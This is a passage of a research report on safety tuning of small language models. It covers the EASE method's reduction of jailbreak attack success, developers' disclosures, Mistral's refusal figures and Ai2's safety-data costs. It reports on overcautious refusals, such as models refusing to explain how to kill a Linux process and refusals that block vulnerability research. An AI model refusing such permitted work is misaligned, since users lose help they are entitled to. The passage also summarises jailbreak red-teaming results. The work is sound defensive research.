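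The first phase teaches the small model to reason about safety. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 harmful prompts from STAR-41K, a dataset from the STAR-1 team. For each prompt, they gave a teacher model the written safety rules for that type of request and had it produce a reasoning trace and an answer. They discarded harmful answers and fine-tuned the small model on the rest without showing it the rules, much as Meta had done with context distillation for Llama 2.

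The best teacher in their trials was DeepSeek's 14B distillation, which did better than the much larger R1. Shi and colleagues suggest that a 1.5B student struggles to learn from reasoning far beyond its ability. The 7B distillation was too weak and sometimes wrote harmful answers even when given the rules. These trials used one student and 250 test prompts, so small differences between teachers could be due to chance. Still, the 14B distillation was able to teach safety when given written rules, even though its series has weak refusals.

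The second phase teaches the student when to reason. Shi and colleagues ran the original chat model on 10,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and selected 1,500 that had jailbroken it. They paired these with safety reasoning, added 1,000 plain harmful requests with immediate refusals and 1,750 ordinary requests with immediate answers, and fine-tuned the student on the whole set.

They compared EASE with ordinary refusal training on the same harmful prompts and with deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for gpt-oss. The first four rows below give the ASR on 2,000 disguised prompts from WildJailbreak's test set, and the last three give the average length of answers to HellaSwag, a harmless test of common sense.

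| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, original chat model | 42.8% | 46.7% | 32.5% |
| ASR, refusal training | 23.3% | 18.5% | 12.7% |
| ASR, deliberative alignment | 11.7% | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| ASR, EASE | 6.9% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Tokens, original chat model | 29 | 37 | 27 |
| Tokens, deliberative alignment | 317 | 331 | 340 |
| Tokens, EASE | 31 | 35 | 33 |

EASE had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on all three models and barely lengthened harmless answers. The models used safety reasoning on about 80% of the disguised prompts, on fewer than 5% of plain harmful ones, and never on the three general benchmarks. Training affected ASR far more than model size did in these tests. EASE cut the 1.5B model's ASR by 36 points, while the trained 1.5B and 3B Qwen models differed by only 1.5 points.

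Without the second phase, the 1.5B model's ASR was 6.5%, about the same as with it, but harmless answers averaged 272 tokens. The first phase therefore provided most of the safety and the second most of the speed. When Shi and colleagues chose the 1,500 reasoning examples at random instead of from the model's failures, the ASR rose to 10.2%.

On a collection of real jailbreaks from the internet, however, deliberative alignment had a slightly lower ASR than EASE for the 1.5B model (2.2% against 3.5%). Against three published attack methods not used in training, EASE kept the ASR between 0% and 6%, compared with 12% to 44% for the original models. This second result is better evidence of broad protection than the WildJailbreak scores, because EASE's training used other prompts from WildJailbreak.

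Shi and colleagues used the same classifier, Llama Guard 3 8B, to filter the training answers and to score the results, so any kind of harmful answer it misses could pass both checks. They also did not test for false refusals. Their general benchmarks cover school subjects, common sense and arithmetic, and a model could do well on all of these and still refuse to explain how to kill a Linux process.

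EASE also starts from chat models that already refuse most plain harmful requests. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the original Qwen2.5 1.5B gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of them, and EASE's second phase relies on these existing refusals when it teaches the model to refuse immediately. DeepSeek's distilled models often fail to refuse such requests, and Shi and colleagues used one only as a teacher. A developer would probably have to restore a distilled model's ordinary refusals before repairing it with EASE.

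## Other developers of small models, from documented safety tuning to none

Developers of other small models differ even more in what they disclose about safety training. NVIDIA publishes some of its safety data. IBM and the Swiss Apertus project describe their safety work but give few figures. Mistral's documentation for its Ministral 3 models covers the rest of the training in detail but does not mention refusals.

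These are differences in documentation, and a model can behave differently from what its documentation suggests. It may have learned to refuse from a teacher model's answers, as happened with the ShareGPT conversations that Bianchi and colleagues studied. A developer can also do safety training without documenting it.

### Who documents what

The table lists the developer that documents its safety data first, then those that mention safety with little detail, and finally those that claim no safety tuning or warn users about its absence. "Not stated" means that the developer's paper and model card don't mention the point, and a dash means that the point is undetermined.

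| Developer | Model and sizes | SFT with refusals | RLHF or DPO with safety data | Adversarial training or red teaming | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Documented with data or method** | | | | | |
| NVIDIA | Llama Nemotron (2025), 8B to 253B | About 31,000 safety examples | – | – | Published training dataset |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Nano (2025), about 30B | Yes | – | Jailbreak prompts in the SFT data | Technical report |
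| **Mentioned without detail** | | | | | |
| IBM | Granite 4.0 (2025), 350M to 32B | Safety alignment, amount not given | – | Bug bounty | Model card and announcement |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus (2025), 8B and 70B | – | Written charter for contested questions | – | Technical report |
| Mistral | Large 4 (2026), 1,000B | – | – | Red teaming before release | Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* |
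| **None claimed, or disclaimed** | | | | | |
| Mistral | Ministral 3 (2025), 3B, 8B and 14B | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | *Ministral 3* (2026) |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3 (2025), 3B | – | Preference data borrowed from Ai2 | – | Release post |
| TII | Falcon-H1 (2025), 0.5B to 34B | – | – | – | – |
| OpenBMB | MiniCPM4 (2025), 0.5B and 8B | – | – | – | Model card |
| Stability AI | StableLM 2 Zephyr (2024), 1.6B | General chat data | General preference data | No adversarial training | Model card |
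| H2O.ai | Danube3 (2024), 0.5B and 4B | – | – | – | Model card |
| TinyLlama project | TinyLlama Chat (2024), 1.1B | General chat data | General preference data | – | Model card |

Several of these models are old by the standards of the field. In July 2026, the European Open Source AI Index, whose performance classes Kalra (2025) introduced, still tracked StableLM 2 1.6B, Falcon-H1 and SmolLM3, as well as Danube3.1, an update of the H2O.ai model in the table. IBM has since released Granite 4.1.

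Apertus is hard to place on the range from documented safety tuning to none. Its developers documented how they wrote a charter of Swiss values and used it to judge answers to contested political or moral questions. But such a charter does not teach a model to refuse a request for help with a burglary, so little can be inferred from it about what Apertus refuses.

SmolLM3 is also a borderline case. Hugging Face trained it partly on preference data from Ai2, a research institute whose published recipe includes safety data. That preference data may have trained the model to refuse some requests, although Hugging Face did not present this as safety tuning.

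StableLM 2 Zephyr and TinyLlama Chat were both trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers that GPT-4 rated for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not for harmlessness. DPO on this data can still favour a refusal if the refusal was rated higher, but a clear and truthful burglary guide would score well on most of these criteria. The use of DPO is therefore not evidence of safety tuning unless the developer also describes the preference pairs.

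### NVIDIA and IBM

NVIDIA discloses more than IBM about its safety data. The dataset it published for its Llama Nemotron models, built from Meta's Llama, has about 33 million examples sorted by category, of which roughly 31,000, or 0.1%, are safety examples. That share looks small next to Llama 2, where safety data made up about a tenth of the mixture in Meta's largest variant.

The comparison is misleading because almost all of NVIDIA's examples are mathematics, code and science problems. Safety makes up a quarter of the roughly 128,000 examples in the chat, instruction-following and safety categories. Those 31,000 safety examples are also far more than the 500 to 1,000 pairs that substantially reduced harmful answers in Bianchi and colleagues' models. Nobody can tell from the counts alone how effective they are among 33 million others, but because NVIDIA published the data, outsiders can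 read the examples, remove them and retrain a model to find out.

For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA combined unsafe requests from its own content-safety dataset with public collections of jailbreak prompts and trained the model on safe answers to them. It trained once on this fixed collection, whereas Microsoft uses a cycle in which a red team attacks each new version. NVIDIA tested an earlier model, Nemotron-Mini 4B (2024), with an automated vulnerability scanner, a labelled safety dataset and human red teaming.

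IBM says in its model card for Granite 4.0 that it aligned the model with safety in mind, but warns that the model may still produce unsafe answers. It urges users to do their own safety testing and tuning. IBM also pays outside researchers through a bug bounty to find ways around Granite's safeguards. IBM gives less detail about its safety training than NVIDIA, which outlines what its training consisted of.

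### Mistral's first model

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. In the model card for the chat version, Mistral described it as a quick demonstration that the base model was easy to fine-tune, and wrote that the chat version "does not have any moderation mechanisms". Mistral invited the community to help it add guardrails.

The company instead offered a system prompt with instructions to assist "with care, respect, and truth" and to avoid harmful or unethical content. Mistral reported that with this prompt the model declined all 175 harmful requests in its test. The model also explained how to kill a Linux process, which Llama 2's 13B chat model refused to do.

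The result shows that a 7B model without documented safety tuning could recognise plain harmful requests when a prompt told it to look for them. The protection disappears if a user leaves out the prompt. It may also fail if a user tries to override the prompt, a situation in which OpenAI's 20B model did much worse than its 120B model. The test of 175 requests does not cover this case, since it included no reported override attempts.

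### How Mistral trained Ministral 3

Ministral 3, the newest Mistral family that includes small models, comes in sizes of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each with a base, a chat and a reasoning version. Mistral placed it on the European market on 2 December 2025.

All three sizes were derived from Mistral Small 3.1, a 24B model. Mistral pruned it to 14B and trained the smaller network to match the original's next-token probabilities. It then pruned the 14B model to 8B and trained again, and repeated the process for 3B. For the chat versions, Mistral then used SFT, training the models to match the probabilities of a stronger model, Mistral Medium 3.

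This could be a source of refusals in Ministral 3 that its documentation does not discuss, if the fine-tuning prompts included harmful requests and Medium 3 tended to refuse them. *Ministral 3* reports that a teacher with preference training produced better students than one with SFT alone, and that the advantage remained after the students' own preference training. The comparison concerned general performance, so it does not show whether refusals pass from teacher to student in the same way.

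The last stage for the chat versions was online DPO. In ordinary DPO, the pairs of answers exist before training starts. Here the model writes two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to each prompt during training, and a reward model estimates the probability $p$ that the first is better. Leaving out some adjustments that Mistral made for stability, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = p\,\ell(y_1,y_2) + (1-p)\,\ell(y_2,y_1)$$

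where $\ell(a,b)$ is the DPO loss with $a$ as the preferred answer and $b$ as the rejected one. If $y_1$ refuses a burglary request, $y_2$ is a burglary guide and $p$ is 0.9, training mostly favours the refusal. With $p$ at 0.2, the same loss would favour the guide. Everything depends on which answers the reward model learned to prefer, and Mistral does not state whether harmlessness played any part.

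Online DPO, like the reinforcement learning that Alibaba used for Qwen2.5, can strengthen refusals only if the model already produces some. If a model refuses a certain request 10% of the time, 81% of its pairs of responses to it contain no refusal. A developer who wants to use online DPO for this would therefore do well to include some refusals in the SFT data first.

Mistral trained the reasoning versions from the base models, so they did not inherit whatever the chat versions had learned about refusing. It fine-tuned them on reasoning traces, used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, images and general chat, and finished with online DPO. In that last stage, it removed the written reasoning before the reward model scored an answer, so harmful material in the reasoning would not have been penalised. Alibaba's guard-based training of Qwen3-4B, by contrast, penalised unsafe reasoning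 as well as unsafe answers.

One of Mistral's experiments is relevant to the weak refusals of DeepSeek's distilled models. When Mistral added more long reasoning traces to the chat models' SFT data, science and mathematics scores rose, but the models began to write out their reasoning and backtrack in ordinary replies. One sample reply begins "Okay, let's try to solve this problem step by step", similar to the openings Wang and colleagues found in the distilled models' answers to harmful questions. Mistral considered this unnatural for a chat model. Avoiding it may also have helped preserve refusals, though Mistral did not test this.

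Mistral's 3B model was harder to train than its 8B and 14B models. Plain SFT on reasoning traces made it repeat itself, sometimes endlessly, until Mistral added a teacher model. Online DPO clearly improved the 8B and 14B reasoning models on chat benchmarks but not the 3B model, although Mistral's human raters preferred the 3B version trained with it. The 3B base model was also more sensitive to training settings than the larger two. These results don't measure refusals, but they suggest that a safety recipe tuned on a 14B model could work less well at 3B, which would fit Meta's finding that its smaller Llama 3 model needed a different data mixture.

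### What Mistral leaves unstated

*Ministral 3* describes no safety dataset or red-team exercise and reports no refusal rate. Mistral AI's *Ministral 3 14B Instruct 2512*, the model card for the largest chat version, has no safety section either. It recommends a low sampling temperature, a small set of tools, and a system prompt that describes the environment and use case. The stated restriction on use is that users must not infringe other people's rights. The warning that came with Mistral 7B no longer appears, and no description of safeguards has replaced it.

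Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which European rules require, covers the 3B models. The only relevant measure the company reports in it is the use of filters and safety classifiers to remove illegal content from the training data. Casper and colleagues found that such filtering is a poor way to teach refusal.

Whether Ministral 3 had safety tuning is unknown. Outsiders cannot check the training data, because Mistral AI does not disclose it. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The policy also covers what Mistral calls the training logic. The public paper and model card may not be Mistral's full account, since the company keeps technical documentation for customers on a separate governance site. Tests of the released models are better evidence than the lack of any mention of safety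 tuning in the paper and card.

### Mistral's later releases

Mistral AI announced Mistral Small 4 in March 2026 under the same permissive licence as Ministral 3 (*Introducing Mistral Small 4*, 2026). Despite its name, the model has 119 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active for each token, and NVIDIA recommends it for customisation and fine-tuning (*Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, 2026).

Mistral has also released the weights of a separate safeguard, Shieldstral. A developer gives it some text or an image, instructions on how strict to be, and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence. As Mistral AI explains, the guard then compares only its scores for the words "yes" and "no", $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$:

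$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The result $s$ ranges from 0 to 1. A developer running a children's app could block everything above 0.2, while one running a tool for crime novelists might block only text that scores above 0.9. Because the question is part of the input, the same guard can check a prompt, an answer or both without retraining.

Mistral has disclosed more about refusals for Large 4, a model with 1 trillion parameters. It offered a preview in early October 2026 and, before publishing the weights, let security companies, selected partners and state authorities red-team a version with "reduced moderation", which CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model* describes as having fewer safety barriers. Mistral published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter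 Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). At least some of the red teaming was therefore done on an earlier version than the one people can download.

Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three public tests, and claims that this is the highest rate of any open-weight model. The news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) repeats the figure and Mistral's warning that the download does not include the protections on its own servers. The report does not make clear whether those protections were on during the tests. If they were, anyone running the downloaded weights should expect a refusal rate below 96.6%. The report also gives no false refusal rate.

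Between 2023 and 2026, Mistral went from saying it provided no moderation to advertising a refusal rate, though only for its largest model. It has published no comparable figure for the models small enough to run on a laptop or phone.

### Why developers leave safety tuning out

Some developers release a model mainly as research. Mistral presented its first chat model as a demonstration, and the TinyLlama project set out to show how capable a 1.1B model could become with a very long pretraining run. Safety tuning would add little to such an experiment and could make its results harder to interpret. That is a good reason to release a base model without safety tuning, but a weaker one for a chat version, which developers make for people to talk to.

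Other developers leave safety work to whoever builds a product with the model. TII advised users of its 2023 Falcon chat models to develop their own guardrails. Stability AI states that it did not train StableLM 2 Zephyr against adversarial inputs and strongly recommends classifiers for prompts and answers. OpenBMB makes users responsible for checking what MiniCPM writes, and H2O.ai warns that Danube may produce offensive content. A bank and a hospital need different safety rules, and neither can expect a general-purpose model to come with the right ones.

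Many people use a downloaded model without adapting it, and a model card's advice to add a classifier doesn't reach those who haven't read it. Wang and colleagues ran all their models with the default chat template and any safeguards that came with them, which is close to what these users get.

A model that is too permissive by default is also harder to correct than one that is too cautious. A company can fine-tune away the refusals of a model it finds too cautious, often cheaply, but a person who finds a model too permissive would have to collect safety data, train on it and check for needless refusals. Developers who leave safety tuning to deployers give the harder job to the people least able to do it, unless the deployer is a company with its own safety staff.

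Fear of false refusals is the most serious of the stated reasons. In *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, Mistral argues that refusals by hosted models can block legitimate vulnerability research and leave a company without help during an attack. It cites a test in which a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then fix it. Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero, which Mistral attributes to refusals.

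A refusal hinders a defender who has to prove that a flaw is real. But the person asking may be an attacker, and a model running on the user's own machine cannot tell which. The example is a reason to narrow refusals in cybersecurity, perhaps with access controls for the riskiest work, but not to leave them out altogether. Mistral itself promotes Large 4's high refusal rate on other harmful requests.

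Whether false refusals are a good reason not to safety-tune a small model depends on whether a developer can teach it to tell harmful requests from merely alarming ones without unacceptable drawbacks. Meta found this harder at 8B than at 70B, so the concern has some basis. But in Microsoft's comparison, Llama 3 8B refused most of the unsafe prompts and made almost no needless refusals. A developer worried about needless refusals can add borderline prompts with helpful answers to the training data, as Meta did, and publish how often the model refuses safe prompts and answers unsafe ones so users can judge the result.

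## Ai2's Tülu and OLMo: what safety tuning costs in data and compute

Ai2, the research institute whose preference data Hugging Face used for SmolLM3, publishes its training data and code along with its weights, so outsiders can count its safety examples and estimate how much compute it took to train on them. About 12% of the fine-tuning examples in its Tülu 3 recipe deal with safety or related refusals, and training an 8B model on them took roughly 23 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The data can cost far more than the compute, particularly if people write it. Experiments by other researchers suggest that a few hundred examples can produce much of the safety improvement, and that a poor safety dataset can make a model less safe.

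### The safety data in Tülu 3

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ai2 fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Ai2 used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the model's answer is correct. The SFT mixture had 939,344 examples, and three of its datasets covered safety.

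| Dataset | SFT examples | Share of SFT mixture | Prompts in the DPO pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 1.2% | 10,983 |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | 5.3% | 26,356 |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | 5.3% | 26,356 |
| Total | 110,983 | 11.8% | 63,695 |

These examples include more than refusals of harmful requests. CoCoNot also covers questions that a model should not simply answer because they are incomplete or have no definite answer. The other two datasets mix plain and disguised harmful requests with harmless ones. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's GPT models, and some from real users and paid annotators. A weaker model wrote the answers that came with WildGuardMix, so Ai2 had GPT-4o write new ones.

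Safety prompts made up 15% of the pool from which Ai2 drew its DPO data. Their share of the final preference mixtures is unclear because Lambert and colleagues list the preference pairs by origin (for example, "SFT reused"), not by skill. GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for harmlessness. StableLM 2 Zephyr's preference data also lacked harmlessness ratings.

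### Scores with and without the safety data

To see what the safety data contributed, Ai2 trained the 8B model again without it. The model's average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Its average on the other 11 tests, which cover skills such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, was 57.1 with the safety data and 56.5 without it, so the data did not visibly weaken those skills. Lambert and colleagues add that CoCoNot's contrastive prompts, which are similar to Meta's borderline prompts, helped prevent needless refusals.

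The gain of 18.4 points probably overstates the effect on unfamiliar prompts. Ai2 held back a second group of tests during development to check for overfitting, but none of them tested safety. Some training prompts also overlapped with the safety tests, so Ai2 deleted 0.7% of WildJailbreak and 1.1% of WildGuardMix. The score of 74.7 is close to the 75.2 of Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B chat model, so it does not mean that the model had no safeguards.

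Some of the gain disappeared in the later stages of training.

| Safety score after | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93.1 | 94.4 | 87.7 |
| DPO | 87.2 | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| RLVR | 85.5 | 88.3 | 86.7 |

The 8B model's average safety score fell 7.6 points between SFT and the end of training. One likely reason is that harmlessness was not among GPT-4o's criteria for the preference data. The RLVR prompts covered only mathematics and precise instruction-following, so that stage did not train the model to refuse either. The average does not show whether the later models gave more harmful answers or made other errors on the safety tests.

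Ai2 trained the 8B and 70B models on the same SFT mixture, so comparing them shows the effect of size more clearly than comparing most released models does. Their safety scores after SFT differ by only 1.3 points. This is consistent with Meta's finding that a smaller model needs a larger share of safety data, because a mixture with plenty of safety data can bring both sizes close to the top of the scale. Ai2 tested the 8B model with all of the safety data and with none of it, and the 70B model only with all of it.

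### GPU-hours for each stage

The GPU-hours below are the number of H100 GPUs (NVIDIA data-centre chips) that Ai2 used for each final run, multiplied by the run's length in hours.

| Stage | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 192 | 3,200 |
| DPO | 80 | 1,216 |
| Reward model | 72 | same model |
| RLVR | 520 | 2,880 |
| Total | 864 | 7,296 |

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Ai2's newer model family, assumes $2 per H100-hour. At that price, the final runs cost about $1,700 for the 8B model and $14,600 for the 70B model, which covers training for every skill, including safety. If a safety example takes as long to process as any other, SFT on the safety data used about 23 GPU-hours (about $45) for the 8B model and about 380 GPU-hours (about $760) for the 70B model.

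These amounts are tiny compared with those used in pretraining. *mSFT* (2026) estimates the compute that Ai2 used for OLMo 2, an earlier family that Ai2 trained from scratch. All the training after pretraining took 0.52% of the total compute for the 7B model, 0.37% for the 13B and 0.32% for the 32B, and SFT was about 3% of that post-training compute. OLMo 2's SFT data came from the Tülu 3 mixture. If safety examples made up the same share of OLMo 2's data as of that mixture, SFT on them took about 0.002% of the 7B model's total training compute.

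### A worked estimate for other sizes

A standard formula gives a rough estimate for models that Ai2 did not train:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens the model trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to compute the model's prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to compute how to adjust the parameters.

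Suppose a developer trains once on 50,000 safety examples of 500 tokens each, or 25 million tokens in total. The times below assume one GPU that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second.

| Model | Operations | Time on one GPU | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | $1.5\times10^{17}$ | 6 minutes | $0.21 |
| 8B | $1.2\times10^{18}$ | 50 minutes | $1.67 |
| 70B | $1.05\times10^{19}$ | 7.3 hours | $14.58 |

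The assumed speed is close to what Ai2 achieved in pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues report 7,700 tokens a second per GPU for Olmo 3 7B and 1,960 for the 32B model. Under the formula, these speeds equal $3.2\times10^{14}$ and $3.8\times10^{14}$ operations a second.

Fine-tuning is slower in practice than the assumed speed, as Tülu 3's training times show. The operation counts in *mSFT* imply an average of about 376 tokens per SFT example. At the assumed speed, two passes over the whole mixture would therefore take about 24 GPU-hours for an 8B model and 206 for a 70B model. Ai2 used 192 and 3,200 GPU-hours, roughly 8 and 15 times as many. Coordinating dozens of GPUs and padding short examples to a common length may explain part of the difference. At Ai2's actual speeds, the safety run in the table would take nearly 7 GPU-hours at 8B and close to 5 GPU-days at 70B, but it would still cost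 only about $14 and $230, respectively.

Smaller projects report similar amounts. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that three passes over 9,000 examples with Qwen3-4B took 1.5 hours on four GPUs. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), one pass of safety DPO took 1.35 to 1.55 hours on a single GPU. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used a hosted training service for models such as gpt-oss-20b and lists costs of about $2 to $50 for batches of one to six runs.

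### What the estimate leaves out

The formula covers one successful pass of SFT. Reinforcement learning takes much more compute. In *Safety Mid-Training*, one such run on a 1.7B model took 10 to 13 hours on four GPUs, or 41 to 53 GPU-hours, while SFT on the larger 4B model took 6 GPU-hours. When Lambert and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on the same preference prompts, PPO ran for 28 hours on two machines and DPO for about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. Adversarial training also takes extra compute because every round includes a search for new attacks.

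Developers also repeat runs to find good settings. For the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Think 32B, a reasoning model, Ai2 tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The four runs used 36,864 GPU-hours, compared with 9,216 for a single run. The final reinforcement learning runs lasted about five days, at least one of which was lost to instability. The random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples, can also affect scores. Ai2 trained the 70B Tülu model with three seeds, and the average scores after SFT ranged from 70.0 to 72.6.

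Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s and cost $2.75 million. Post-training took about 9 of those days, or 16%, whereas the estimate for OLMo 2 was below 1% of training operations. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because elapsed time includes evaluations, failures and idle GPUs. A reasoning model also trains on much longer answers.

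Generating the data can take more GPU time than training on it. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), Ai2 used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on synthetic data and prompt filtering for Olmo 3. The 56 days of training amount to about 1.4 million GPU-hours. Ai2 generated the data on an older, slower type of GPU, and the work covered all skills, most of them unrelated to safety, so the figure can't tell us how much compute a safety dataset needs.

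Experiments take much less compute on a small model, which is one reason Ai2 developed the Olmo 3 recipe on models of 7B parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32B model. A developer that releases only small models still needs compute for such experiments, but can repeat them many times because each one uses little.

### The price of human and synthetic data

Training cost grows with model size, but the cost of writing and labelling data does not. A developer can use the same safe answer to a burglary request to train both a 1B and a 70B model. Data therefore accounts for most of the cost of safety-tuning a small model. A small model may also need more safety data than a large one, if Meta's finding about the share of safety data holds more widely.

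Lambert and colleagues describe synthetic data as cheaper than human-written data but give no price for either. To get a sense of scale from invented numbers, suppose a person earning $20 an hour needs 5 minutes to write a safe answer, while a language model costs $10 per million tokens.

| Item | Cost for an 8B model | Cost for a 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 answers written by people | $83,000 | $83,000 |
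| 50,000 answers written by a model | $250 | $250 |
| One training pass, at Ai2's actual speeds | $14 | $230 |

If people write the data, it costs thousands of times more than the 8B model's training run. The ratio depends on wages and prices, but these would have to change enormously for the training run to cost more than the data.

Preference labels and red teaming also take people's time. At one minute each, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would have taken about 23,000 hours, or nearly 12 years of full-time work. At the rates Meta reported for red teaming its 7B model, finding 1,000 prompts that draw a violating answer would take about 560 hours in the early rounds and 2,200 in the later ones, when the model was safer. At the invented wage, that would cost about $11,000 and $44,000.

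Ai2 avoided most of the labelling cost by using a model as the judge. It had five models rate the same 10,000 prompts and their answers, then trained on each set of ratings. The resulting safety scores ranged from 61.6 to 62.8. Ratings from the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B led to a score of 62.2, compared with 62.7 for GPT-4o's. A developer can therefore choose a cheap judge with little loss in safety score. The test did not include human judges, so it does not show whether their labels would have produced a safer model.

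Synthetic answers also need checking. Bianchi and colleagues reviewed GPT-3.5-turbo's safe answers by hand before training on them. Results can also depend on which model writes the answers. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qwen3-8B's attack success rate after DPO was 18.9% with answers from one model and 21.3% with answers from another.

### How few examples can be enough

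A developer may not need 50,000 safety examples, since Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred were enough. At a hypothetical five minutes each, one person could write 600 examples in 50 hours. That number equals 3% of the number of ordinary instructions in their experiment. The researchers reduced the computation needed by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Results were very similar for LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B. A small dataset was also less likely than a large one to make the model overcautious.

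Ai2 used almost 200 times as many safety examples, but it was also trying to solve a harder problem. Bianchi and colleagues tested mostly plain malicious instructions, while WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix also contain disguised ones. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model to refuse an open request for a burglary guide, but not necessarily the same request inside a role play.

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, reduced the requirement to about 0.5% of the ordinary data, which would be 100 examples next to Bianchi and colleagues' 20,000 instructions. Their method needs no safe answers at all. They fine-tuned a base model on ordinary instructions, let it answer toxic prompts, and used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick out 1,000 harmful answers as a source of training examples. They then trained the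 base model to move away from such answers while it learned from ordinary ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \sum_t \Big\| e(y_t) - \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\, e(v) \Big\|^2$$

This simplified form leaves out the averaging over examples. The SFT loss applies to the ordinary examples and the second term to the harmful ones. Each token $v$ has an embedding $e(v)$, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. The method measures the distance between the embedding of $y_t$, the next token in the harmful answer, and the average embedding of the tokens to which the model gives high probability. A larger distance lowers the loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

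If the next word in a burglary guide is "lock", a simpler penalty that only makes "lock" less probable might push the model towards "latch", which is just as harmful. A penalty based on distance in meaning discourages both words. Lu and colleagues also tried the simpler penalty and found that it needed more harmful examples and produced worse answers.

They tested four base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 518 toxic prompts. By the end of training, an automatic scorer rated the answers as nearly harmless. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the loss penalizes bad outputs without specifying what to write instead, so an evasive or empty answer could score well. Bianchi and colleagues warn that their own scorer, built on the same kind of model, often rated helpful answers as harmful.

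The method did not get rid of needless refusals either. Lu and colleagues conclude that safe answers in the training data do not cause them. When they also trained their model on another model's safe answers to prompts that only seem toxic, its general language ability deteriorated. Ai2, however, found such contrastive prompts helpful. The two projects used different losses and very different amounts of data, so one project's result may not carry over to the other's recipe.

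### When safety data makes a model less safe

More safety data can also increase harmful answers. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers fine-tune a finished chat model for a task and add some safety data to protect its refusals. They used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven tasks, including arithmetic, medical questions and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 safety examples in total, from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the seven tasks and three tests of harmful requests.

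| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| With random BeaverTails examples | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| With BeaverTails examples chosen by DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| With random Aegis examples | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| With Aegis examples chosen by DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe and almost tripled Llama 3's attack success rate, while the same number from Aegis made them safer. Accuracy on the tasks changed by no more than about 2% in most cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the damage. The damage also varied by task. Llama 3's attack success rate rose from 16% to 79% after training on a test of common sense but did not rise after training on translation.

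Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to noisy examples in BeaverTails, a dataset Microsoft had also used for Phi-3. Another method they tested supports this explanation. Keeping only refusals of harmful requests, then sampling evenly across types of hazard, lowered Llama 3's rate from 59.2% to 27.9%. That was still higher than with no safety data, so keeping only refusals was not enough.

DataRx, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, selects the examples that would correct the model most. It first feeds the model 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers and records its internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. The average activations for each group form a refusal centre and a compliance centre. For each candidate example, it then calculates

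$$\text{score} = R(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - R(x, y_{\text{own}})$$

where $R$ measures how much closer an answer lies to the refusal centre than to the compliance centre, averaged over all layers. The safe answer $y_{\text{safe}}$ comes from the dataset, and $y_{\text{own}}$ is what the model itself writes in reply to the same prompt $x$. If the model already refuses to write a burglary guide, the two answers score about the same and the example adds little. If it writes a phishing email on request, the difference is large and DataRx selects that example.

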